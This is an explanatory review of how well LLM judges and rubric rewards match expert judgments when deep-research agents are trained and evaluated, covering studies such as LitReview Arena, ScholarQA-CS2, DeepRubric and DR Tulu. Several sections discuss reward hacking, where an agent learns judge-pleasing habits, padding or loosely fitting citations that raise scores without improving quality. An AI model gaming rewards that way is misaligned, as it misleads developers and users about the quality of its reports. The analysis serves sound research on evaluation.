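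Physicians themselves often disagree about whether an answer meets such criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged the same answer against the same consensus criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Differences in individual physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria.

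This kind of disagreement makes the grade of a single answer uncertain, but it tends to average out over the 3,140 cases behind the main result. A systematic difference would not average out, so if DeepSeek penalises long answers more than doctors do, the true loss is smaller than 28 points. All three judges found a loss, so it is fairly certain that there is one, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

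### Medicine is the worst case

The researchers repeated the experiment in science, general dialogue and writing. In each area, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared the untrained and trained models' answers without a rubric. The percentages below are the untrained model's share of wins, excluding ties and cases where a judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

The last column shows the change in a different appropriateness score. DeepSeek awarded this score using the same four criteria in every subject: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids needless material and repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

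| Subject | Untrained model wins (DeepSeek) | Untrained model wins (GPT) | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

Both judges prefer the untrained model in medicine but overwhelmingly prefer the trained one in writing. So, at least by these judges' standards, rubric training with a weighted sum does not always make answers worse.

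Science is the most relevant case for research agents, because its test questions come from ResearchQA, the scholarly benchmark also used to test DR Tulu. The two judges reach opposite conclusions there. DeepSeek preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, yet when it applied the criterion on needless material separately, at most 1% of those winning answers passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained answers they had beaten. DeepSeek seems to accept the extra length in exchange for a more complete answer, while GPT does not. Neither position is obviously wrong, since a reader who wants a survey of a field may welcome breadth that would be dangerous in advice to a man with chest pain. ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA (61.1 against 62.9), partly because it left out niche items that a survey should include.

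The rubrics partly explain the differences. In medicine, merely naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points. In science, where a criterion may require deriving a threshold energy, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. But adding correct, unrequested material raised the reward by 10.8 to 22.7 points in all four subjects, so that effect cannot explain why writing improved. The researchers leave that question open. They also note that the science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question, while the others average 27 to 32, so they cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's shape.

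### A gain that survived without the rubric

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, an October 2026 paper from the investment company Vanguard, reports that gains from training with a rubric persisted when judges graded without it. The task was much narrower than writing a report. The model being trained, Qwen3-1.7B, only rewrote factual questions as search queries. A fixed search system then found passages, and a fixed language model used them to answer the question.

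The rubric came from experts' grades and explanations for about 100 rewritten queries. A judge's rubric score made up 15% to 45% of the reward, and the rest depended mainly on whether the search found passages containing the known answer. Afterwards, two judges rated the final answers from 1 to 10 without the rubric, and these ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. When the reward counted the top three passages, adding the rubric raised the average rating from 0.743 to at most 0.755. When it counted the top ten, the average rose from 0.753 to at most 0.762.

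These gains are small, and the paper reports no such ratings for the untrained model. It identifies one judge as Mistral-7B and the other only as OpenCompass, an evaluation platform rather than a model. It doesn't name the training judge either, so readers can't check the claim that the grading judges come from other model families.

The paper also takes the judges' disagreement, about 0.12, as evidence that they score independently. This figure is the average standard deviation of the two ratings for each answer, which is half the difference between them. Mistral's ratings were about 0.21 higher on average, which alone accounts for about 0.11. Most of the reported disagreement could therefore come from Mistral's higher ratings, even if the two judges had the same preferences.

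Using weak judges matters less here than it would for grading a research report. Both judges had the correct answer alongside the one they were grading, so they mainly had to compare the two. The policy also had little chance to exploit the judges' stylistic preferences, because another model wrote the answers.

The better evidence comes from a program that checked, without relying on any judge's preferences, whether the top three search results included a passage with the correct answer. They did for 71.9% of the original questions, 71.9% of the queries from the policy trained on search results alone, and 73.6% to 74.0% of the queries when the rubric was added to training. These results support a modest but real improvement in search queries, though they appear to come from one training run per setting.

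## How far judges and experts agree on deep-research reports

Most of the grades discussed so far came from language models, even where people had written the criteria. A few research groups have asked subject experts to read deep-research reports and compared their verdicts with a judge's. These studies measure how far the judge's scores differ from the experts' and where the two rank reports differently. None of them grades the same agent before and after training, so they don't measure the gain from training, and expert comparisons of judge-trained agents are much rarer. The existing studies can still show what kinds of report a judge overrates, and therefore which way its rewards would push an agent trained on them.

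### Literature reviews compared by matched experts

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *LitReview Arena*. They recruited 105 annotators who had written AI papers and matched each of them to topics in their own areas. For each topic, an annotator saw two anonymous drafts of a literature review side by side and decided which one covered the literature better, supported its claims better, organised earlier work more clearly, suggested better research directions, and was the more useful starting point overall. Annotators could also answer "tie" or "both bad". They made about 3,000 such judgments, each with five verdicts.

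People wrote some of the drafts, and four AI agents and five standalone language models wrote the rest. The AI systems won 208 of the 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts on overall usefulness, or 23.0%. GPT-5.2, the best of the nine, came close to the human drafts on claim support but was well behind on structure and research suggestions. Agents built for literature reviews did better in a smaller test but were also behind the human drafts. Developers have since released stronger models, so the 23.0% describes an earlier generation.

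Zhao and colleagues then had an LLM, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, judge 500 of the comparisons. They turned both sets of verdicts into Elo-style ratings like those used in chess, where a 200-point lead means an expected win rate of about 76%.

| | Experts' rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1668.8 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449.1 | 2490 |

The experts ranked the human drafts first of the ten entries, while the judge ranked them eighth, ahead of only GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the usual Elo formula, the experts' ratings imply that GPT-5.2 beats a human draft about 22% of the time, and the judge's imply that it practically always does. If this judge supplied the training rewards, a policy would score higher by writing like GPT-5.2 than by writing like the human drafts that experts preferred.

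Zhao and colleagues suspect that the judge mistakes the fluency typical of language models for quality. This fits the results on style in *Preference Leakage*, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it. They could have, for instance, had a model rewrite the human drafts and then judged them again.

### Which systems the correlation covers

The paper summarizes the disagreement with a Spearman correlation of 0.467 between the judge's and the experts' rankings on overall usefulness, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The paper does not specify which systems the rankings cover. Three of the five reported correlations (0.552, 0.442 and 0.430) could come from untied rankings of ten entries but not of nine, so the rankings probably include the human drafts as the tenth entry.

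That matters because a single entry that drops from first place to eighth lowers the correlation. The last two columns below show the correlations recalculated from the published ratings, with and without the human drafts.

| Question | Reported | All ten entries | Nine AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 0.552 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Claim support | 0.442 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Structure | 0.467 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
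| Research suggestions | 0.430 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Overall usefulness | 0.467 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The recalculated values for ten entries don't match the reported ones. This may be because the reported figures compare the judge with the experts on only the 500 sampled comparisons, while the published expert ratings use all comparisons. But the judge ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, and most of the disagreement is about the human drafts.

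Zhao and colleagues conclude that judges do moderately well on coverage but are unreliable on structure and research suggestions. Among the AI systems alone, however, agreement is best on structure and suggestions and worst on coverage. The low figure for coverage is probably partly noise, since the experts' ratings put three of the systems within 24 points of each other. It also partly reflects how the judge ranked systems from its own family. Among the AI systems, it ranked Qwen Deep Research third on coverage, where the experts ranked it sixth, and it ranked Qwen3-235B, which is the same model as the judge, fifth instead of seventh. The judge did not rank either Qwen system below its place in the experts' order on any of the five questions. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but two systems are too few to establish it.

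A correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because the nine systems differ greatly in quality. The experts' overall ratings run from 400 to 1449, and any judge that can tell a good draft from a poor one will get most of that order right. Single comparisons are a harder test:

| Question | Judge and expert agree | Two experts agree | Two judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
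| Claim support | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

The first column somewhat understates the judge's agreement with experts, because the judge gets only half credit whenever the expert answered "tie" or "both bad". Even so, the gap on overall usefulness, between 60.6% and 86.1%, is wide. The paper's text states that experts agree with each other on research suggestions more than the judge agrees with them, but its figures show the opposite. Experts seem to have no common standard for a good research suggestion, or at least none that leads them to agree in side-by-side comparisons.

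The two judges in the last column, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, come from different companies. On every question, they agreed with each other more than Qwen agreed with the experts, just as the two judges in *RubricAtlas* agreed with each other more than with a finance student who graded the same material. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that language models share preferences.

### Calibrating a judge with experts' choices

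Zhao and colleagues also built a calibrated judge, LitJudge, which is an ordinary language model with a longer prompt and unchanged weights. For each new comparison, a program adds to the prompt up to three earlier comparisons with a similar structure and up to three on similar topics, along with the experts' verdicts on them. It also adds up to three research gaps from human-written drafts as examples of good suggestions.

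With Qwen3-235B as the underlying model, the correlation on overall usefulness rose from 0.467 to 0.792. The largest rise was on research suggestions, from 0.430 to 0.842, and the smallest on coverage, from 0.552 to 0.576. Randomly chosen examples alone raised the correlation on overall usefulness to 0.634, so about half of the improvement came from seeing any expert verdicts at all.

The choice of judge mattered as much as the calibration:

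| Judge model | Uncalibrated | With LitJudge's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |

The 0.467 figure comes from the worst of four judges. Claude without calibration agreed with the experts slightly more than Qwen did with calibration.

It is less clear what LitJudge learned. If the Qwen judge had moved the human drafts from eighth place to first and changed nothing else, the recalculated correlation over ten entries would have risen from 0.64 to 0.98. A judge could learn from the prompt to favour human writing, since human drafts win most of their comparisons in the expert verdicts and supply all the sample research gaps. It could do this without getting any better at telling two AI drafts apart. Zhao and colleagues drew the examples and the test cases from the same set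 of 500 comparisons, although they report that the benefit carried over to held-out subfields. A correlation over the AI systems alone would show whether calibration helps a judge compare AI drafts, which is what agent developers need.

### Five experts on a computer-science benchmark

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared only AI reports. It examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark on which DR Tulu gained 16.0 points. The researchers work at the Allen Institute for AI, and several of them had helped build the benchmark. Its score is the average of four measures that Gemini 2.5 Flash applies: how many of the expected points a report covers, how much of the report is relevant, how many of its claims are fully supported by their citations, and how many of its citations support their claims.

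Five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, ranked reports that six systems wrote in answer to 200 questions. They ranked three reports at a time by their own preference, with ties allowed. Two annotators ranked each set of three, and they agreed on 55.0% of the pairs of reports. The language-model judge agreed with the annotators on 51.6%. Each pair had three possible outcomes, so random guessing would produce agreement on roughly a third of them.

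These figures suggest that the judge can stand in for an expert almost as well as another expert could. But when Hwang and colleagues kept only the pairs both annotators agreed on, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time. In the remaining pairs it reversed their preference or produced a tie, so differences of taste between experts don't fully explain the judge's disagreement with them.

Ties account for part of the low agreement between the annotators, because a pair counted as a disagreement if only one annotator declared a tie. According to the paper, giving half credit in these cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit can recover at most half of the missing 45 points, which would bring agreement to 77.5%.

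The judge and the experts agreed more closely when ranking the six systems by average score (Kendall's tau of 0.40) than when ranking individual reports (0.25). The judge ranked Elicit, a commercial research assistant, second of the six systems, and the experts ranked it fifth. Leaving Elicit out raised tau for the systems to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had reformatted all the reports to look alike, and they suspect that this lowered the experts' opinion of Elicit's reports. Whatever the cause, adding more questions would not have corrected Elicit's rank, because averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones. The same problem would arise with an agent whose training had filled its reports with features that raise the judge's scores but not the experts'.

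Agreement with the annotators varied little by judge, ranging from 51.5% to 57.1% across six judge settings with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The judges' scores also correlated strongly with one another, at 0.73 to 0.92, though all the judges applied the same rubrics.

### When experts and judges answer different questions

Overall preference was a poor check on any single measure. In a further round, four of the annotators chose questions close to their own fields, then ranked the reports and rated each one on the benchmark's separate measures. The judge's coverage score matched their overall preference on 25.0% of pairs and their own coverage ratings on 58.3%. A judge and an expert can largely agree on a criterion even when the expert prefers the other report for reasons the criterion leaves out. Low agreement with preferences may therefore result from a bad judge, bad criteria,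 or both.

The annotators also had different reasons for their preferences. One annotator's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. A benchmark can use the average of their judgments as a target, but that average doesn't match any one expert's standard.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the judge's agreement with annotators changes when the annotators have deeper expertise. All five annotators wrote new questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and graded the reports that answered them. The judge agreed with their overall preferences on 57.3% of pairs, compared with 65.0% when they had only picked questions near their field. They conclude that an LLM judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist.

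That is plausible but far from settled. The two percentages come from 75 and 60 pairs, and the difference of 7.7 points is smaller than its standard error of about 8. The questions also differed, and one of the six systems was replaced because the team had lost access to Elicit. Agreement on relevance moved in the opposite direction, from 43.3% to 54.7%.

The clearest level gap comes from a follow-up on citations, in which 15 researchers in AI and language processing and the judge checked the same 80 claims against the cited passages. They agreed on 69% of the claims, and in 85% of the disagreements the judge accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected. The judge therefore found full support for about 22 percentage points more of the claims than the researchers did (0.31 × 0.85 minus 0.31 × 0.15). In a study of guardrails for research agents, the judge also gave a higher score than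 human raters did (4.48 versus 4.04). Leniency about citations would open a gain gap if a policy learned to cite sources that only roughly fit its claims.

### Why agreement rates differ between benchmarks

Other benchmarks report higher agreement than ScholarQA-CS2. Hwang and colleagues list five that also compared a judge with experts' pairwise preferences. Two, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench, were also used to test DR Tulu. The others are OpenScholar, which covers scientific questions, DeepResearchGym, which uses real users' queries, and DeepResearch-ReportEval, which uses curated queries on general topics.

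| Benchmark | Systems compared | Experts agree with each other | Judge agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchBench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | 4 | not reported | 61.1% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | κ = 0.87 | κ = 0.72 |

These figures don't provide a valid ranking of the judges, because the benchmarks treat ties differently and DeepResearchGym reports Cohen's kappa instead of a percentage. The choice of systems matters even more, as Hwang and colleagues showed by recalculating their own results for subsets of the six systems with the same judge and annotators.

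| Systems | Experts agree with each other | Judge agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| A strong one and a weak one | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| A strong, a middling and a weak one | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |

The same judge can thus agree with experts 84% or 43% of the time, depending on which reports it has to compare. The comparison between the best two systems is the most relevant to training because they are closely related. One is the institute's own agent, and the other is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on questions and answers collected from the institute's ScholarQA system. An agent before and after a round of reinforcement learning may be just as closely related. A benchmark's high agreement rate, measured on systems of very different quality, is little evidence that its judge can tell which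 of two such versions an expert would prefer.

### What helps a judge to agree with people

The wording of the criteria greatly affects how far judges and experts agree. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, and nine annotators graded 303 reports against them. The paper uses "experts" to mean people with a strong background in science or engineering, not specialists in each topic. On yes-or-no verdicts, three LLM judges agreed with the annotators at a macro-F1 of 0.72–0.76. When a language model rewrote the criteria with added qualifiers and examples, agreement fell to 0.51–0.56.

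Agreement rose slightly when people added short examples to the criteria, so the drop after rewriting was not due to the extra detail itself. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis. If the annotators' verdicts were still based on the original wording, part of the drop arose because the judge was applying different criteria from the annotators. This would still be a problem for a developer, because the rewritten criteria would no longer measure what they were meant to measure.

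Rubrics written by people are not always better than those written by language models. Hwang and colleagues showed annotators three rubrics for a question they had just worked on. A language model had assembled the ScholarQA-CS2 rubric from several systems' reports, another rubric came from a language model without those reports, and people wrote the third. The ScholarQA-CS2 rubric won 70% of its comparisons, while the human-written one won 28%. These two studies suggest that a rubric's source material and careful wording matter more than whether a person or a model wrote it.

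Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, tested how much expert knowledge of a task helps an LLM judge grade reports. For each of 50 report-writing tasks, a specialist listed what a competent report should contain, as statements a judge could check. For the validation, two experts in the topic rated each of 45 reports, and the study averaged the results of five LLM judges.

| What the judge receives | Pairwise agreement with experts | Pearson correlation |
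|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall grade | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Broad dimensions as well | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 101 detailed criteria as well | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| The specialist's list as well | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| *Two experts, for comparison* | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The specialist's list improved the judges' agreement with the experts, but splitting the dimensions into 101 general criteria did not. The general criteria probably failed to help because one such as "the analysis is sound" leaves the judge to work out what a sound analysis of the topic would contain, and the judge may lack the knowledge to do so. Han and colleagues also found that the five judges agreed more with each other when they had the list. Even then, the judges' scores correlated less closely with the experts' than the experts' did with each other.

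### Errors and research steps that a judge overlooks

Experts disagree with one another, so their preferences are an uncertain standard. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on them by using a language model to insert one fault into a copy of each finished report, such as an omitted piece of evidence or a passage that strays off topic. Two annotators then checked that the fault was present in the copy and absent from the original, so the better report in each pair is known in advance.

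The best of 14 judges that scored whole reports, GPT-5.3-codex, gave the clean version a higher score than the version with planted faults in 47.5% of 200 pairs. Ties count as misses, so this is not worse than chance. But a tie is also a failure in training, because the policy loses no reward for a fault that the judge overlooks. Scoring reports in smaller chunks helped, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%, the best result for reports among the four judges tested this way. The planted faults are small by design, and Wang, He and colleagues recommend also studying the errors that agents make on their own.

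A final report also shows little of the work behind it. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a platform on which 17 students and industry researchers compared reports from three agents on 176 questions and rated the agents' intermediate steps. GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, ranked first for its reports, but annotators approved only 74.66% of the steps they rated, compared with over 90% for each of the other two. They may have rated its steps lower because the platform displayed them as short, abstract messages, not because the research was worse. Even so, the two rankings show that a report's grade cannot be used to grade the research behind it.

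### Experts who see the judge's verdict first

Some validations report far higher agreement than any of these studies. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, annotators who saw the judge's verdict endorsed it 97.5% of the time. In DeepResearch-ReportEval, experts ranked the reports blind, and the judge agreed with them on 61.1% of pairs. The judges and tasks also differ, but asking annotators to endorse a verdict rather than rank reports blind could by itself produce much of such a gap.

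Hwang and colleagues went back to the 20 reports on which annotators and the judge had disagreed most and picked out 151 passages that one side had called relevant and the other irrelevant. They showed the annotators the judge's answer, with its reasons where available. The annotators could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective and accept the judge's answer as viable. The annotators kept their own answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. Those grading questions near their field often switched, while those who had written the questions more often called the difference subjective.

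Suppose experts reach the same verdict as a judge in 55% of cases when they can't see its answers. If they would keep their own answer in 16% of the remaining cases after seeing the judge's, they would reject 0.45 × 0.16, or about 7%, of its verdicts. Measured agreement with the same judge would then be 55% in a blind validation and 93% in one where experts start from its verdicts.

Some experts switch to the judge's verdict because it identified something they had missed, and the blind figure wrongly counts those cases against the judge. Others defer because the reasons sound good or because rechecking a long report takes effort, which inflates the endorsement rate. An endorsement rate measures how often a verdict is defensible, so it can be high even when the opposite verdict is also defensible. The blind figure is more informative for ranking agents, since it depends on what experts would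 have chosen without the judge's help. Experts who only approve the verdicts they are shown may accept "the trained agent's report is better" for a pair where they would have accepted the opposite verdict just as readily.

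## What experts say about research agents trained on judge rewards

To measure how much an agent gained from training on a judge's rewards, people would have to read its reports from before and after training without knowing which were which. DeepRubric-8B's developers instead asked people to compare it with a rival, DR Tulu. DR Tulu's developers had a language model do the grading, using experts' answers as the key.

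### Trained by Qwen, graded by Gemini and GPT

In *DeepRubric*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gathered documents before writing the research question and its rubric. Most developers start with a question and ask a language model what a good answer should contain. Zhu and colleagues started with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A model split the topic into ever narrower sub-questions and looked up documents for each, producing a tree with about 39 end points. It then merged about five of these into one research question and turned their content into about seven criteria. The aim is to limit the rubric to information that the question calls for and the documents contain.

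The policy, which started from Qwen3-8B, first imitated 200 example reports and then trained for 140 GRPO updates on this reward:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{citation}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The training judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and also determines 60% of the citation reward. A program computes everything else: whether the report has the required format, whether the agent made at least six tool calls, and whether the citations are valid, numerous and evenly spread. In total, the judge determines 62% of the reward and the program 38%. A well-formatted report with six tool calls and enough valid, evenly spread citations earns the program's full 0.38 even if its content is wrong. But once every draft in a group earns the full 0.38, it cancels out of GRPO's comparison, and only the judge's scores separate the drafts.

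DeepRubric's judge receives the supporting evidence along with each factual criterion, unlike DR Tulu's. To test whether such rubrics detect errors, Zhu and colleagues took 750 of the trained agent's reports and introduced errors into three to five names, dates, years or negations in each. With DeepRubric's rubrics, the original scored higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 86.8% for rubrics that a model had written from the question and a web-style search. The test covers the kind of text that training had produced, but not padding, poor choice of sources or weak reasoning. Its questions also came from the pool built for training.

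Judges from two other model families graded the trained agent on three public benchmarks. The last column gives DR Tulu's scores after 1,900 updates, as listed in *DeepRubric*.

| Benchmark | Grading judge | Before RL | After RL | Gain | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5 | 86.0 | 6.5 | 86.8 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 64.8 | 75.2 | 10.4 | 74.3 |
| DeepResearchBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 43.6 | 5.6 | 43.4 |
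| Average | | 60.8 | 68.3 | 7.5 | 68.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised the judge's scores for Zhu and colleagues' agent by 7.5 points, which put it 0.1 points ahead of DR Tulu. Their main claim is that the agent reached this level with much less compute, using about 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning compared with about 9,700 for DR Tulu. The version of DR Tulu that its developers trained for 4,000 updates averaged 69.8 on the same three benchmarks, higher than both.

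Even the differences on single benchmarks are too small to mean much. Shao and colleagues ran one agent twice on ResearchQA, and its score on each question changed by an average of 9.8 points. Zhu and colleagues used 200 questions. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, the difference in average score between two runs of that size has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is as large as DeepRubric-8B's lead on ResearchQA. DR Tulu's score may also come from a different set of questions. *DeepRubric* lists scores for DR Tulu before reinforcement learning that match those of Shao and colleagues to the decimal, and Shao and colleagues used 776 ResearchQA questions.

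### How independent the benchmark judges were

Zhu and colleagues argue that their gains had to carry over to judges outside the training judge's family. The reward did come from a Qwen model, but GPT-5.1 played a large part in preparing the training data. It wrote the 200 example reports and checked every question and rubric, revising 91.5% of them, dropping 7.9% and leaving 0.6% unchanged. Another GPT model, GPT-4.1-mini, then graded ResearchQA, where the gain was largest.

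The example reports matter less, because if GPT-4.1-mini prefers their style, that preference raised the "before" score too. The revised rubrics could have inflated the gain itself, but an experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that they did not. They trained another agent for 75 updates on rubrics revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of GPT-5.1. It scored 76.0 on ResearchQA, compared with 74.2 for the agent trained on GPT-5.1's revisions. If GPT-4.1-mini favoured habits learned from GPT-5.1's rubrics, the agent trained on those rubrics should have scored higher.

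Zhu and colleagues saw no sign in longer training of the collapse reported in *Rubric Dropout*, where a second judge's scores fell while the training judge's kept rising. When they doubled the number of updates on the same questions, the average score fell by only 0.2 points. When they also doubled the number of questions, it rose by 1.3 points. But 280 updates is a short run, and all these scores come from language models.

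### Thirty pairs of reports

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the worry that their agent had adapted to judges instead of writing better reports, and they had three people with research experience compare it with DR Tulu. They collected one report from each agent for each of 30 evaluation questions. The evaluators all read every pair without knowing which agent had written which report, and the order of the two agents varied between pairs. For each pair, they chose the better report or declared a tie on each of three dimensions. The table gives the majority verdicts.

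| Dimension | DeepRubric-8B better | Tie | DR Tulu better | Sign test, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and support from sources | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0.13 |
| Citation quality | 11 | 12 | 7 | 0.48 |
| Overall preference | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0.50 |

The last column is calculated from these counts using a two-sided sign test, which leaves out ties. It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two agents were equally good and each remaining pair were a coin toss. For 15 against 7, that probability is about 13%. DeepRubric-8B would have needed to win 17 of those 22 pairs to bring it below 5%. On overall preference, DeepRubric-8B won 12 of 20 decided pairs, which is compatible with a true share between 36% and 81%.

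Zhu and colleagues reasonably treat the result as a check on the direction of the difference, not an estimate of its size. The evaluators and the benchmark judges both found the two agents close, so their rankings don't clearly disagree, but a disagreement could easily go undetected with 30 pairs.

The evaluators may also not have been specialists in the questions' subjects. Someone with research experience can check whether a cited page contains a claim, but may not notice that a report has left out the most important study. Zhu and colleagues report only the majority verdicts, so readers cannot tell how often the three evaluators agreed.

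A larger sample would have settled which agent people prefer, but not how much training improved either one, because both had trained on judges' rewards. Suppose training had taught both agents habits that add ten points to a judge's score and nothing to quality. The judge and the evaluators could then agree perfectly about which agent is better, even though ten points of each agent's gain in judge score reflected no improvement in quality. This is plausible because both agents started from Qwen3-8B, both learned from weighted rubrics, and Zhu and colleagues adapted their citation reward from DR Tulu's.

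The same evaluators could have measured the gain from reinforcement learning by comparing DeepRubric-8B with its version from before that training, which scored 60.8. Neither *DeepRubric* nor *DR Tulu* reports such a comparison.

### Citations supplied most of the gain

The benchmark scores show where such a comparison would matter most. Both papers report separate results for the four measures that make up the ScholarQA-CS2 score, and these are the gains from reinforcement learning on each.

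| Measure | DR Tulu, before | DR Tulu, after 4,000 updates | Gain | DeepRubric-8B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of expected points | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| Relevance of the text | 91.0 | 98.8 | 7.8 | −0.2 |
| Citations that support their claims | 65.3 | 90.5 | 25.2 | 7.6 |
| Claims fully supported by citations | 51.6 | 71.6 | 20.0 | 10.8 |

The two citation measures account for about 70% of the overall gain for both agents. Hwang and colleagues found that this judge scores those measures too generously. If training taught the agents to cite passages that look right but don't quite support the claim, part of the gain is false.

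The reward gives some encouragement to do that. In both agents' training, the judge gives each cited claim two scores. One is for support, at 1, 0.5 or 0, and the other is for relevance, at 1 or 0. The reward for the claim is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{support} \times \text{relevance}}{\text{support} + \text{relevance}}$$

A claim with a relevant but only partly supporting source scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Under DeepRubric's judging prompt, a claim can be "partially supported" even if a small part of it contradicts the source. For example, a sentence that correctly reports a trial's drug, patients and outcome but gets the size of the effect wrong could still score 0.67. If the judge thinks such a sentence needs a citation, leaving it uncited scores zero, so an agent will score higher by attaching a roughly fitting source.

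One experiment suggests that the agents did not simply learn to exploit the citation reward. Shao and colleagues split DR Tulu's training into two branches at update 650 and left the citation reward on in only one. By update 1,300, the branch without the reward scored 86.7 on ScholarQA-CS2, and the branch with it scored 86.4. If the agents had been exploiting the reward, the branch that kept it should have scored higher. However, both branches had trained with the reward for the first 650 updates, so both could have kept habits from that period.

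In the human comparison, citation quality had the most ties, 12 out of 30. The ties don't show whether either agent's citations had improved, and they would be expected if both agents had learned the same citing habits from almost the same reward.

### What the shared judge added on ResearchQA

Shao and colleagues tested whether their method depends on a strong commercial judge by training a second agent for 1,000 updates, with Qwen3-8B as both the judge and the writer of the criteria. Their experiment also gives a rough idea of how much DR Tulu's score on ResearchQA owed to using GPT-4.1-mini as both the training judge and the grading judge.

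| Benchmark | Grading judge | Trained with GPT models | Trained with Qwen3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 69.2 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 2.5 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8 | 85.3 | 0.5 |
| DeepResearchBench | Gemini models | 40.1 | 39.1 | 1.0 |

The difference on ResearchQA, which GPT-4.1-mini graded, is the same as on DeepResearchBench, which Gemini models graded. If training on GPT-4.1-mini's rewards had given a special advantage when GPT-4.1-mini was the grader, the difference should have been larger on ResearchQA. The difference is largest on HealthBench, whose judge is closely related to the training judge, but that may be because the GPT models gave better medical feedback.

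DeepRubric-8B supports the same conclusion. It scored 75.2 on ResearchQA, about as high as DR Tulu after 1,900 updates, without ever receiving a reward from the grader, GPT-4.1-mini.

These comparisons suggest that using the same model as the judge in both training and grading added little to DR Tulu's score. They are not strong evidence, because each training run was done only once and the run with Qwen covered only a quarter of DR Tulu's full training. They also cannot reveal a bias that Qwen, GPT and Gemini judges share.

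Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward does not always mean a better agent. When they started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B, without first training it to imitate example reports, the agent earned higher rewards than DR Tulu but scored much lower on the benchmarks. They suggest that the benchmark judges apply different criteria, that the agent may have learned the training judge's preferences, and that a judge comparing several poor answers may choose between them on superficial features. Because the training judge and the benchmark judges ranked the two agents differently, anyone who chose between them by training reward would have picked the one with lower benchmark scores. Among versions from a single run, however, higher rewards usually went with higher benchmark scores.

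### Experts' answers, graded by GPT-4.1

Experts contributed to the evaluation of DR Tulu by supplying an answer key. Shao and colleagues built a test called GeneticDiseasesQA from information that a group of medical professionals and geneticists had collected on 24 disease-causing gene variants. The group wanted to know which patients might benefit from a type of gene-targeted drug, and two members had to agree on each entry. Shao and colleagues turned the entries into 47 questions, such as how a given variant causes disease, and hid the source publication from the agents that used their search tools.

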